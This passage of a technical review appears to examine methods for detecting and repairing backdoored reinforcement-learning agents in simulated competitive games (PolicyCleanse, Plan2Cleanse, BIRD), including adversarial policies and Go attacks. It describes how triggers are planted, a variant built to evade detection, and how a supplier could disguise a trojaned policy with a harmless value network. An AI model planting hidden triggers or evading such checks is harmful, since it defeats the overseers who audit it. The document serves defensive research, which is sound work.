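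Results from training the original players also support using a fixed seed. Bansal and colleagues found that agents in a penalty-kick game could not learn to kick when the positions of the ball and the players varied widely from the beginning of training. With no variation, the agents learned to kick, but only from one ball position. This limitation is serious for a player but harmless for a probing policy, which only has to make the suspect agent collapse under one seed.

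A probing policy trained on one fixed seed, however, can fail even if the agent has a backdoor. The backdoor may be impossible to trigger from that starting position, or the policy may have stopped improving too early. Guo and colleagues therefore train a separate probing policy for each of many seeds. The trigger detection rate is the share of seeds on which the policy finds a pseudo-trigger, and they classify an agent as trojaned if this rate is above zero.

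The number of seeds has a large effect on a rule of this kind. If the probing policies succeed on a share p of all possible seeds, the probability of at least one success with K randomly chosen seeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

The table gives this probability for three invented values of p.

| Share of seeds on which probing succeeds | 3 seeds | 20 seeds | 60 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 18% | 45% |
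| 10% | 27% | 88% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Trying more seeds makes a trojaned agent easier to catch. Even if its backdoor responds on only one seed in ten, 60 seeds will almost certainly expose it. But more seeds also raise the risk of a false alarm. If a clean agent collapsed on just 1% of seeds, a defender who tried 60 would wrongly flag it 45% of the time. The rule is safe only if clean agents almost never collapse, and in the main trials Guo and colleagues found no pseudo-trigger for any clean agent.

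In the TrojanSeeker version, Guo and colleagues called an agent trojaned only if the share of successful seeds exceeded a threshold, and they suggested 10%. With 60 seeds, that would require at least seven successes, which a clean agent that collapsed on 1% of seeds would reach less than once in 100,000 tests. But a trojaned agent whose backdoor responded on 5% of seeds would nearly always pass, whereas the later rule would catch it about 95% of the time. Which rule is better depends on how often clean agents collapse and on whether a missed backdoor does more harm than a false alarm.

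### Computing cost

Guo and colleagues timed the training on an Nvidia 2080 Ti, a gaming graphics card, with Intel Xeon processors. A run of 2,500 iterations took about 357 minutes for ants and 381 for humanoids, or roughly six hours. The probing policy usually found its first pseudo-trigger within 1,000 iterations, which took 138 minutes for ants and 154 for humanoids.

Testing a trojaned agent usually takes less compute than testing a clean one, because the defender can stop at the first success. To clear an agent, the defender must run every seed for the full number of iterations. If the six hours cover only one seed, which is unclear from the published figures, 60 seeds would take 15 days on a single card. The runs are independent, so a defender with more hardware can do them in parallel.

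Guo and colleagues consider the amount of training acceptable because training a competitive agent from scratch takes, by their account, millions of iterations. That figure is hard to reconcile with the original work. Bansal and colleagues phased out their step-by-step rewards over 500 iterations in most games and put that stage at 10–15% of training, which implies a total of about 3,300 to 5,000 iterations. Each iteration, however, included 409,600 steps of play. The two papers presumably count iterations differently, so it would be fairer to compare the number of simulated steps.

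## Controlled trials of detection

In the main trial of PolicyCleanse, Guo and colleagues tested 50 trojaned and 50 clean agents for each of the four combinations of game and body. They report that the method classified every agent correctly.

They ran the probing over 500 environment seeds. Within 2,000 training iterations, the trigger detection rate reached at least 11.6% for trojaned ants and 36.6% for trojaned humanoids, and it stayed at zero for clean agents. The claimed 100% accuracy is for 2,500 iterations. A rate as low as 11.6% can still give perfect accuracy, because one success on any seed is enough to call an agent trojaned, and a defender who tried all 500 seeds on one ant would have 58 successes at that rate.

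It is unclear whether each agent faced all 500 seeds. If each training run covers one seed and takes about six hours, testing 100 agents on every seed would take 50,000 runs per game, or 34 years on a single graphics card. If Guo and colleagues instead shared 500 runs among the 50 trojaned agents, each agent had ten seeds, and a success rate of 11.6% per seed would expose only 71% of them. Clean agents that faced few seeds would also have had few chances to set off a false alarm.

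The trial included trojaned agents whose failing policy is to move at random or stand still. PolicyCleanse found pseudo-triggers for these agents on fewer seeds than for the standard, fast-failing kind. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to the first group's lower failure rate. The rate was also less certain in You Shall Not Pass and in Run to Goal with ants than in Run to Goal with humanoids. Guo and colleagues suspect this is because the agents in those two games are more competitive. For ants, the smaller change in reward during a collapse may be another reason.

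PolicyCleanse missed one variant, a slower-failing backdoor that Guo and colleagues built to evade it, so the 100% figure does not cover that attack.

### Longer waits and longer triggers

Guo and colleagues varied the length of the observing phase from 20 to 60 steps for humanoids to see how much the phase contributes. They tested each of 50 agents with 60 seeds and counted a success if the probing policy found at least one pseudo-trigger. Accuracy rose with the length of the phase and peaked at 50 steps. They report the same pattern for ants.

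With 60 seeds, even a very poor probing policy should do well. If every agent had a trigger detection rate of 5%, about 95% of them would show at least one success. An accuracy clearly below that would mean that probing almost never worked on a given seed. The length of the wait is therefore one of the most important settings in the method. A defender who chose too short a wait in an unfamiliar game could clear a trojaned agent even after testing many seeds.

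The result also fits how quickly the failing policies lose. Wang and colleagues found that a failing humanoid took 40 to 63 steps on average to lose, depending on the game, so a test that ended 30 steps after the trigger would miss many of the falls. Guo and colleagues say they chose 50 steps empirically. They used separate agents to choose the length of the performing phase, but do not say whether they did the same for this number.

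PolicyCleanse also varied the trigger's length from 10 to 50 steps without changing the detector's settings. The method worked at every length and detected longer triggers more often. Shortening the trigger to make it less noticeable therefore also makes the agent harder to catch, but reduces the damage the attack does.

### Why three seeds were enough

In another experiment, Guo and colleagues varied the number of seeds from one to four. They drew the seeds at random 1,000 times over 50 agents, again counting a success when at least one seed produced a pseudo-trigger. Accuracy was about 80% with one seed in three of the four games. With three or more, PolicyCleanse detected every backdoor.

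This does not follow from the rates in the main trial. If the seeds are independent and every agent has the same trigger detection rate, the formula from the previous section gives these chances of detection:

| Trigger detection rate | Where the rate comes from | 3 seeds | 10 seeds | 60 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.6% | Main trial, minimum for ants | 31% | 71% | 99.9% |
| 36.6% | Main trial, minimum for humanoids | 75% | 99% | over 99.9% |
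| 80% | Single-seed accuracy in three games | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The gap remains even if the seeds are not independent. The chance of at least one success in three attempts cannot exceed the sum of the three separate chances, which is 34.8% if each is 11.6%. This limit also holds if agents differ, because it applies to each agent's own rate and therefore to the average. Even if 11.6% were the median agent's rate, at least half of the agents would have no more than a 34.8% chance of detection.

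The two experiments must therefore measure different rates. The most likely explanation is that the phrase "at least" in the main result marks its rates as minimums. Guo and colleagues plotted the standard backdoor together with the weaker variants, so 11.6% and 36.6% may be the rates for the variants that were hardest to find. The experiment with one to four seeds may have used only standard agents. The paper does not say which agents either figure describes, so this explanation is an inference.

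A later reading of the same results supports it. Chen and colleagues, who built the tree-search detector Plan2Cleanse, put the original detection rate for humanoids at 80% after 3,000 episodes, which matches the accuracy from one seed. At this rate, three seeds would catch 99.2% of agents, which looks the same as 100% on a graph.

Training time could also account for some of the gap. The minimum rates apply to 2,000 iterations, and Guo and colleagues do not state how long they trained in the experiment on the number of seeds. A third possibility is that the 80% includes clean agents. If half of the agents were clean and all of them were judged clean, a detection rate of 60% would give 80% accuracy overall. This reading is less likely, because Guo and colleagues define success as finding a backdoor.

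A defender does not know which kind of failing policy an attacker has chosen, so relying on three seeds would be risky. At a detection rate of 11.6% per seed, three seeds would miss about 69% of trojaned agents, and the defender would need 38 seeds for a 99% chance of detection.

### A retest by another group

In 2026, Chen and colleagues reran PolicyCleanse in Run to Goal and compared it with random actions and with their own method. They trained ten trojaned agents for each of the two bodies and used 500 seeds, with up to 1,000 games per seed.

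Plan2Cleanse searches for triggers without training a probing policy. From a given starting position, it simulates the results of different opponent actions and builds a tree of action sequences. It then makes more of its attempts near the actions that have lowered the suspect agent's reward the most. Before accepting a sequence as a trigger, it replays the sequence to check that the effect repeats.

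| Method | Trigger detection rate, ants | Trigger detection rate, humanoids |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 58.6% | 3.0% |
| PolicyCleanse | 59.5% | 60.9% |
| Plan2Cleanse | 94.6% | 99.7% |

The retest confirms that training a probing policy works for humanoids. The trained policy found a pseudo-trigger on 60.9% of seeds, about twenty times as many as random actions did. At that rate, three independent seeds would detect 94% of agents. This is slightly below the original claim, but PolicyCleanse had a smaller budget in the retest than in the original trial.

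The result for ants is much less favourable. PolicyCleanse beat random actions by less than one percentage point, while the rates varied by about 20 points around their averages. Guo and colleagues had not tried random actions as a detector, so they could not have seen this. Chen and colleagues suggest that an ant's narrower range of movement makes it easier to hit a trigger by accident. On these figures, a defender testing ants could skip the training and play random actions against the suspect agent.

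Some of the random successes could be statistical noise. Chen and colleagues also use a threshold of four scaled median absolute deviations, though they measure the ant's usual reward against random actions instead of a motionless opponent. If ordinary rewards followed a bell curve, at least one of 1,000 random games would cross this threshold by chance on about 3% of seeds. The observed rate is 58.6%, so either the random actions set off the backdoor or ants have disastrous games much more often than a bell curve predicts. Replaying each candidate should remove most one-off disasters, which favours the first explanation.

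Chen and colleagues also tested both detectors on a simulated mobile-phone network, where the suspect agent assigns devices to base stations and sets transmission power. A malicious device supplies the trigger through a sequence of signals. The researchers grouped the backdoors by how easily the trigger activates them.

| How readily the backdoor responds | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
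| Almost every time | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| With medium frequency | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Rarely | 12.1% | 73.5% |

PolicyCleanse is as good as the tree search when the backdoor responds easily, but it loses most of its power when the backdoor rarely responds, because the probing policy then has few successes to learn from. In the last row, the standard deviation for PolicyCleanse is 13.3 percentage points, which is more than the average. This suggests that some agents had a rate close to zero, and that extra seeds would help little with those agents.

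Chen and colleagues compared a rival method with their own, so they had an interest in the outcome, but they used the same number of games for both methods. By their count, the tree search also needed fewer simulation steps for each trigger, with 46 against 765 for humanoids and 384 against 1,296 for ants.

### How much the absence of false alarms shows

PolicyCleanse flagged none of the 50 clean agents in each of the four games, but a sample of that size cannot rule out a moderate false alarm rate. If the true rate were 3%, a trial with 50 clean agents would still produce no false alarms 22% of the time. The usual 95% upper limit on the rate is 5.8% for each game. Combining the games gives zero false alarms in 200 agents and lowers the limit to 1.5%, but this assumes that the games have the same false alarm rate.

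These limits matter because most of the agents a defender examines are presumably clean. Suppose that one agent in 100 is trojaned and that PolicyCleanse catches every one. Among 10,000 agents, it would flag all 100 trojaned agents and, at a false alarm rate of 5.8%, about 574 clean ones, so only about 15% of the flagged agents would be trojaned. At a false alarm rate of 1.5%, the share would be about 40%.

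The number of seeds for each clean agent makes an even larger difference. The two ways of dividing the 500 seeds lead to very different conclusions:

- If the 50 clean agents in a game shared 500 runs, zero successes would allow a true rate of up to 0.6% per seed. A defender who tried 60 seeds on a clean agent could then raise a false alarm 30% of the time.
- If each clean agent faced all 500 seeds, the total would be 25,000 runs. The upper limit would drop to about 0.012% per seed, and 60 seeds would cause a false alarm less than 1% of the time.

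Both calculations treat the runs as independent, which is generous, since runs on the same agent are likely to resemble one another.

Chen and colleagues ran their full search on clean models in every environment and found no valid trigger. This result offers some further reassurance because their search finds triggers more often than PolicyCleanse does. However, they describe the test only as a brief sanity check and do not say how many clean models they used.

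### Other differences between the trojaned and clean agents

The clean and trojaned agents in the main trial differ in more than the backdoor. In Run to Goal and You Shall Not Pass, Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the clean agents, which are feed-forward networks with no memory of earlier steps. The trojaned agents are LSTMs trained by behaviour cloning.

| | Clean agents | Trojaned agents |
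|---|---|---|
| Network in Run to Goal and You Shall Not Pass | Feed-forward, two layers of 128 units | LSTM, two layers of 128 units |
| Network in Sumo | LSTM, two layers of 128 units | LSTM, two layers of 128 units |
| Training | Reinforcement learning | Behaviour cloning |

Either difference could affect a test that works by provocation. During reinforcement learning, an agent often gets into awkward positions through its own mistakes and can learn to recover from them. If a strange opponent pushes a cloned agent into a position missing from the recordings it learned from, it has no practice in recovering. An LSTM can also carry the effects of a disturbance forward after the opponent has stopped moving. A cloned LSTM might therefore collapse under probing even without a backdoor.

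A suitable control would be a clean clone, an LSTM of the same size trained to imitate only recordings of normal games. If the probing policy found no pseudo-trigger for such agents, the backdoor would be a much more convincing explanation for the successes. Guo and colleagues do not report this control, so their trial shows only that PolicyCleanse can separate two groups of agents that differ in memory, training and backdoor. It gives little indication of how often the method would falsely flag clean agents trained by imitation.

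Several results suggest that the backdoor is still responsible for much of the difference. PolicyCleanse finds pseudo-triggers less often for agents whose failing policy is random or motionless, even though these agents are built and cloned in the same way as the standard ones. The detection rate also rises with the length of the planted trigger. If general fragility explained everything, neither the failing policy nor the trigger length should matter much. In the retest, random actions also set off very few trojaned humanoids, so those agents do not fall over at every unfamiliar movement.

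The argument is weakest in Sumo. The clean and trojaned agents there both use LSTMs, but the trojaned ones often fall when they meet unfamiliar behaviour, probably because they have overfitted to their normal opponents. Guo and colleagues report that even an untrained probing policy can make them fall, so a high detection rate in Sumo is poor evidence that the policy has learned to find triggers.

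A user might reasonably reject such a Sumo agent anyway, because it cannot cope with an unusual opponent. But an overfitted agent from an honest developer could fall in the same way, and the test would wrongly classify it as trojaned. An untrained probing policy would be a useful baseline, since it would show how many of the successes require no learning.

### Pseudo-triggers compared with the planted triggers

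If PolicyCleanse finds the planted backdoor and not some other weakness, its pseudo-triggers should have something in common with the attacker's trigger. Guo and colleagues compared the effects and the movements of the two kinds of trigger.

In each game, the trojaned agent's accumulated reward falls after a pseudo-trigger much as it does after the planted trigger. This is only modest evidence of a match, because the probing policy earns its reward by causing a collapse, so any successful pseudo-trigger should lower the suspect agent's reward, whatever its origin.

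The comparison of movements is more informative. Guo and colleagues show the opponent's body at the last step of a normal action sequence, of a planted trigger and of a pseudo-trigger. The pseudo-trigger looks similar to the planted one in several games and different from normal play in all of them. However, each picture shows only one moment from a single example.

They also plotted the action sequences with t-SNE, which arranges data with many dimensions on a flat map so that similar items tend to lie close together. For humanoids, the pseudo-triggers cluster near the planted triggers. For ants, the match is less clear because the planted trigger lies on the border between normal actions and pseudo-triggers. The maps help identify groups, but t-SNE does not reliably preserve the distances between them.

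Chen and colleagues drew the same kind of map for the triggers their tree search found. These clustered close to the planted triggers for both ants and humanoids, and lay apart from the behaviour recorded with a clean model. A more thorough search may come nearer to the planted trigger, but the two teams tested different trojaned agents.

Guo and colleagues argue that the pseudo-triggers do not exploit natural weaknesses, because clean agents had no pseudo-triggers and most pseudo-triggers lie closer to the planted triggers than to normal actions. The first point depends on whether the clean agents are a fair comparison. The second is inconclusive because a sequence that exploited a natural weakness, as adversarial policies do, would probably also look different from normal play.

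Guo and colleagues' data would allow a sharper test, which they do not report. Each of the 50 trojaned agents in a game has its own random trigger actions. If the probing policy recovers planted triggers, the pseudo-trigger for one agent should resemble that agent's trigger more than it resembles the other 49 agents' triggers. If the policy mostly exploits a weakness the agents share, the pseudo-triggers should resemble one another regardless of what the attacker planted.

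### BIRD and the search through the agent's own value estimates

*BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) proposed a different detector and tested it in ten environments. The detector looks for a change to the suspect agent's observations instead of a sequence of opponent actions. The BIRD researchers are separate from the Plan2Cleanse team, and two of them also worked on the original BackdooRL attack.

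BIRD is based on how attackers usually insert a backdoor into a reinforcement-learning agent. During training, they give the agent a high reward for acting badly when the trigger is present. The agent's value network, which estimates future reward, learns from these altered rewards, so it should give an especially high estimate when the trigger appears, even though the agent is about to do badly.

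The defender uses this mistaken optimism to find the trigger. Chen, Guo and colleagues search for a perturbation Δ, a set of changes to the numbers in the observation, that makes the agent expect as much reward as possible. Leaving out some details, the search solves

$$\max_{\Delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[ Q_\pi\big(s+\Delta,\; \pi(s+\Delta)\big) \right]$$

Here Q is the agent's estimate of the return from taking an action in a given state, and the average runs over the states that the agent usually visits. The search favours perturbations that change few numbers and form a smooth patch, because visual triggers are usually small and compact.

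The defender then adds the perturbation at every step and measures what the agent really earns. The score is the change in average true reward, divided by the largest reward difference possible in the environment:

$$\phi = \frac{\bar{\eta}(\pi, \Delta) - \bar{\eta}(\pi)}{\eta_{\max}}$$

BIRD flags the agent if φ is −0.9 or lower. In a clean agent, the value network has learned from true rewards, so a perturbation that raises its estimate should improve play or do nothing. In a trojaned agent, such a perturbation should make performance collapse. A detector of this kind therefore needs to find both a high value estimate and poor performance.

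Chen, Guo and colleagues tested three of the games from the PolicyCleanse trial: You Shall Not Pass, Sumo with humanoids, and Run to Goal with ants. They trained five trojaned and five clean agents for each game. Their trojaned agents closely resemble the original ones. In Run to Goal with ants, for instance, the trigger lowered the win rate from 49.7% to 22.5%, while Wang and colleagues measured a drop from 49.9% to 23.8%.

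They summarise the results with the F1 score, which counts correct detections against both kinds of error:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct detections}}{2 \times \text{correct detections} + \text{false alarms} + \text{missed agents}}$$

A perfect detector scores 1. On You Shall Not Pass, BIRD scored 0.667. With five trojaned and five clean agents, only three outcomes give this score:

| Trojaned agents detected | Clean agents wrongly flagged | Total errors |
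|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 |

If the score comes from a single set of ten agents, BIRD therefore made at least three errors. A detector that flags every agent, shown in the last row, would score just as well. The results for this game do not fit the description "nearly perfect".

Chen, Guo and colleagues show the scores for Sumo and the ants only in a bar chart. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence with samples this small. Zero false alarms among five clean agents is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 45%.

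The BIRD paper also compares its measure with an older one that judges an agent by the size of the recovered trigger. On You Shall Not Pass, it reports an F1 score of 0.263 for the older measure and calls this the best result after careful tuning. But the test used five trojaned and five clean agents, so a threshold lenient enough to flag all ten would score 0.667. No combination of hits and errors on those ten agents can produce a score of 0.263, either. The paper may have averaged several runs or tuned for something other than F1, so the size of BIRD's advantage in this game is uncertain.

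The threshold of −0.9 is also hard to apply to these games. In You Shall Not Pass, their trojaned agents won 52.8% of games without the trigger and 16.5% with it. If only the final result of the game counts and η_max is the gap between always winning and always losing, this drop gives a φ of −0.36. Even an agent that lost every game after the trigger would only reach −0.53. In Sumo, where the normal win rate is 28.9%, the lowest possible φ is −0.29. Chen, Guo and colleagues say that −0.9 suits agents whose normal reward is close to the maximum, and refer to their supplement for other cases. An agent that wins half its matches against an equal opponent is far from that maximum, so the rule needs a different normalisation or threshold to flag any agent in these games.

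The reasoning may not fit agents trained by imitation. Behaviour cloning uses no reward, true or false, and produces no value network, so someone has to supply one before BIRD can run. The result depends on where that network comes from. Wang and colleagues trained the failing policy by reinforcement learning to get a low true reward, so a value network from that stage could rate a loss highly. But a value network fitted to the finished agent's true rewards would give triggered states a low estimate, because the agent is about to lose. Maximising that estimate would lead the search away from the trigger.

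*BIRD* states in its main text that the method applies directly to attacks by an opponent, and gives the detailed argument in its supplement. The poor score on You Shall Not Pass is consistent with such a mismatch, but one game with ten agents cannot establish the cause. Retraining on the recovered perturbations restored most of the lost wins, which suggests that the perturbations were at least somewhat related to the backdoor.

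A malicious supplier could also exploit the dependence on a value network by delivering the trojaned policy with a harmless value network, as Chen, Guo and colleagues note. PolicyCleanse avoids this problem because it never uses the suspect agent's value network. Its pseudo-triggers are also movements that an opponent has performed in the game, whereas a perturbation to 380 numbers may describe a position that no opponent could bring about.

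No study compared PolicyCleanse and BIRD directly. Chen, Guo and colleagues write that no earlier work detects backdoored policies, although they cite the first version of PolicyCleanse as a defence elsewhere in their paper. They left it out of their repair experiments because it was still a preprint without public code. In the 2026 retest, Chen and colleagues ran PolicyCleanse on the competitive games but BIRD only on Atari, where the trigger is a patch in the image.

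## Evidence that clean agents can collapse too

A provoked collapse proves that an agent has a backdoor only if clean agents withstand the same provocation. There was reason to doubt that they do even before BackdooRL. In experiments presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2020, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents that made ordinary agents fall over in two of the games that PolicyCleanse uses.

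### Adversarial policies against ordinary agents

Gleave and colleagues attacked agents that Bansal and colleagues had released with their games. Each agent had learned by playing past versions of its opponent for between 680 million and 1.36 billion steps, and none had a planted backdoor. The adversarial policy trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many. It could play against the frozen agent without limit but had no access to the inside of the agent's network. The policy's only reward came at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie.

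In You Shall Not Pass, the adversarial policy played the blocker and won 86% of 1000 games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It dropped to the ground in contorted positions and never stood up, and the runner fell without touching it. In Sumo a player loses as soon as it falls, so the adversarial policy learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One clean humanoid fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Two other humanoids lost 62% and 45% of their games, less often than they lost to the strongest normal opponents. Clean agents for the same game can therefore differ greatly in how easily they collapse.

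To find out why the runner fell, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from it. They replaced the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a fixed value from a typical starting position and left everything else unchanged.

| Blocker | Wins when the runner sees it | Wins when the runner cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial policy | 86% | About 1% |

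A runner that can't see its opponent does worse against a normal blocker but is almost completely protected from the adversarial policy. The harm therefore comes from what the runner sees, not from physical contact. A planted trigger also works through what the agent sees, so a defender could hide the opponent to rule out physical contact as the cause of a collapse, but this wouldn't show whether an attacker had planted the weakness.

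Unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner. Blockers that moved at random or exerted no effort each won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass. The same two kinds of opponent also won less than 1% of games in Sumo, but this is weaker evidence because a humanoid that goes limp falls and loses by itself. In a penalty-kick game that neither backdoor paper uses, they won as many as 30% to 50% of games, so a motionless opponent can be effective in some games.

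Ants were much harder to exploit than humanoids. Gleave and colleagues tested them only in Sumo, and suggest that the adversarial policy did poorly because an ant's opponent controls fewer of the numbers it observes (15 joint positions, compared with 24 for a humanoid). They left out Run to Goal because it differs from You Shall Not Pass only in how a player wins. Their results therefore cover two of the four combinations in the PolicyCleanse trials, both with humanoids.

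### Strong Go programs and the limits of retraining

Even very strong players can have such weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested an adversary against KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions before each move. It loses to human amateurs, so it beats KataGo by exploiting a specific blunder rather than through general skill. Other Go programs share some of this weakness, and human experts have learned to exploit it without a computer's help.

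Retraining against a known attack works well, but new attacks keep appearing. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024; presented at the AAAI conference in 2025) tested three defences by training fresh adversaries against each. Their win rates depend on how many positions the defended program searches per move.

| Defence | Adversary's win rate | Positions searched per move |
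|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of the known attack, December 2023 version | 91% | 512 |
| Same version, another adversary | 65% | 4,096 |
| Training on more examples, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 81% | 512 |
| Same program, another adversary | 42% | 65,536 |
| A different type of network (a transformer) | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games after the nine rounds won only 4% when the program searched 4,096 positions. The adversary that won 65% of games won 27% when the program searched 65,536 positions, according to *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same research by the institute FAR.AI.

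The simulated games show a similar pattern. When Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner against its adversary, the adversary's win rate dropped to about 10%, but a newly trained adversary won at least as often as the first had before the retraining. The new adversary won differently, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. Retraining therefore seems to have removed some of the runner's confusion but left it open to physical obstruction.

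Other results are more encouraging. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) reports that retraining made agents in two-player games substantially more resilient to adversarial policies from several algorithms. *ResTNet* (2024) describes a partly transformer-based Go network that greatly reduces the average success rate of the known attack from 70.44%. But Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against one fixed attack is easy, so success against existing adversaries doesn't show how an agent will perform against new ones.

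These results mean that a collapse does not prove an agent has a backdoor, even if the agent is skilled or its developer tried to harden it. They are weaker evidence about how often a short test would raise a false alarm, because the Go adversaries could play to the end of the game.

### Nearly the same objective

A probing policy and an adversarial policy both learn by playing against a frozen agent and trying to make it do badly. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that earlier work on adversarial policies reverses the sign of the attacked agent's reward. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) also defines the goal as minimising the fixed agent's return, but requires the adversary to be a best response to some policy.

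If R is the frozen agent's reward, an adversarial policy π solves

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R^{(t)}\right]$$

while a probing policy solves

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t R^{(t)} - \gamma^N R_S^{(N)}\right]$$

where R_S is the final reward for the observing phase. If the performing phase lasted for the whole game and the final reward depended on who won, the second problem would become essentially the first. Neither formula contains anything that refers to a backdoor.

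| | Adversarial policy of Gleave and colleagues | Probing policy |
|---|---|---|
| Time in which it can act | Whole game | First 10 steps (humanoids) or 40 (ants) |
| Final reward depends on | Winning the game | A collapse while it stays still |
| Rewards before the end | None | Suspect agent's reward, reversed |
| Starting conditions | Vary between games | Fixed by one environment seed |
| Learning algorithm | PPO | PPO |
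| Training time | About 8 hours on four processor cores | About 6 hours with a graphics card |

The fixed seed makes the probing policy's task easier, because the policy needs to exploit the agent from only one starting position. Training time doesn't obviously disadvantage it either, though the hardware differs. If the method can distinguish a planted backdoor from a natural weakness, it must rely mainly on the short performing phase and the stillness that follows.

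### The reply from Guo and colleagues

Guo and colleagues respond to this objection by arguing that their pseudo-triggers do not exploit "natural Trojans", their term for weaknesses that no attacker planted. They found no pseudo-triggers in clean agents, and most of those they did find lie near the planted triggers and far from normal actions. They write in the main text that an appendix contains further experiments on the question, but it only repeats these two results.

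Their first point is only that clean agents have no natural trigger "according to our detection criteria". The clean agents in their You Shall Not Pass trial were feed-forward networks trained by reinforcement learning, as was the runner that lost 86% of its games to an adversarial policy, so both probably have serious natural weaknesses that a 60-step test does not reach. Such weaknesses would not cause false alarms under the current settings, but they could if a defender changed the settings.

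The second point is weaker, because adversarial policies are also far from normal play. Gleave and colleagues recorded the activity inside an attacked agent's network and found that it resembled the activity in normal games less when the agent faced the adversary than when it faced an opponent moving at random.

Closeness to the planted triggers appears more specific, but it has another possible explanation. Guo and colleagues gave their trojaned agents random trigger actions, and Gleave and colleagues describe their adversaries' behaviour as seemingly random and uncoordinated. On a map that also includes purposeful, coordinated play, two kinds of erratic movement could sit close together with nothing else in common. Neither paper tests this explanation, but a defender could do so by adding the movements of adversarial policies and of random opponents to the map.

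### What a short performance and a pause can separate

The probing policy might not make clean agents collapse, because during the observing phase they face an opponent that does nothing. In You Shall Not Pass, the clean runner almost never lost to such an opponent. To cause a false alarm, the probing policy would have to do lasting damage in its first 10 steps.

A trojaned agent's memory lets it keep playing the failing policy while its opponent does nothing. Most of the clean agents in the trial had no such memory, so an earlier disturbance could affect them only through the positions and movements of the two bodies. The pause should therefore help distinguish a lasting switch of policy from a weakness that appears only under continuous interference.

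However, the separation is incomplete. An agent that loses its balance in step 9 may hit the ground in step 30, whether or not it has a backdoor. The opponent's posture also remains visible after the opponent stops moving, and the adversarial policy in You Shall Not Pass won through its posture. A probing policy could in principle move into a confusing position and stay there.

Ten steps leave little time for this, but the performing phase is four times as long for ants, and an ant can be flagged without falling. Adversarial policies did poorly against ants in Sumo, which is reassuring, but that result comes from a different game and measures defeats, whereas PolicyCleanse measures unusually low rewards.

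Guo and colleagues varied several other settings but not the length of the performing phase. Clean humanoids have therefore been tested only at the two ends of the range. They never collapsed when the opponent acted for 10 steps, and they collapsed up to 88% of the time when an adversarial policy acted for the whole game. False alarms presumably begin somewhere in between, but no published trial has found where. This matters to a defender who wants to give the probing policy more time, for instance to perform a longer trigger.

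### The missing control experiment

The experiment that would settle the question combines clean clones, trained like the trojaned agents but only on games without a trigger, with longer probing. The researcher would test both groups with performing phases of increasing length, up to a whole game. The possible results have quite different implications:

| When clean clones collapse | What it would mean |
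|---|---|
| At the published settings | Some of the reported detections reflect the fragility of cloned agents |
| Only in longer performing phases | The published settings are sound, and the length at which collapses begin is an upper limit for defenders |
| Never | A collapse is strong evidence of a backdoor even in long tests |

The last result would be surprising for humanoids, because adversarial policies defeated them so often. The second seems most likely if the pause works as intended, but this is a guess.

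Showing with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 1% would require testing about 300 clean clones without a single false alarm. With three seeds per clone and six hours per seed, testing one performing-phase length would take about 225 days on one graphics card, or just over a week on 30 cards.

A simulator would also allow a more direct test of whether the agent has switched policies, though no source proposes it. After the performing phase, the researcher could return both bodies to a normal standing position but leave the suspect agent's memory unchanged. An agent that had only lost its balance should then play normally, while a trojaned agent whose memory still held the trigger should keep losing. The researcher would again need clean clones for comparison, because what a network keeps in memory might disrupt its play after the reset even without a backdoor.

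## Repair experiments: retraining on the triggers found

A defender who has flagged an agent can discard it or try to repair it. Researchers have tested three kinds of retraining on the competitive games. The first gives the agent more practice on normal games, the second teaches it to imitate corrected versions of the games it lost, and the third erases part of its network before retraining all of it.

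### Fine-tuning on normal games

In the attack paper, Wang and colleagues tried the simplest repair. They generated 1,000 games in which no opponent performed the trigger, trained the trojaned agent on them for 200 epochs (passes through the data), and then tested it in 1,000 games. Chen, Guo and colleagues, who developed BIRD, later fine-tuned their own trojaned agents in a trigger-free environment as a baseline for their repair. The table gives the agent's win rate against an opponent that uses the trigger, before and after fine-tuning.

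| Game | Wang and colleagues | Chen, Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 23.8% → 39.0% | 22.5% → 21.5% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 9.9% → 5.0% | not tested |
| You Shall Not Pass | 17.0% → 23.8% | 16.5% → 18.4% |
| Sumo | 10.9% → 22.5% | 11.2% → 12.5% |

In the first set of results, fine-tuning recovers 67% of the wins lost to the trigger in Sumo, 58% for the ants and 21% in You Shall Not Pass. In Run to Goal with humanoids, it lowers the agent's win rate from 9.9% to 5.0%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Over 1,000 games, that drop is too large to be chance, although another training run might have ended differently. Win rate is also a poor measure in this game, because most triggered games already ended in a tie before the repair. An agent that stopped falling but still never crossed its line would show no improvement.

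The second set is much less encouraging. The agents start within 1.3 percentage points of the originals, but fine-tuning changes their win rates by only −1.0 to +1.9 points. The procedures may differ. Wang and colleagues trained on a fixed set of games, whereas Chen, Guo and colleagues describe fine-tuning in the environment, which suggests reinforcement learning. Their figures are also averages over five agents.

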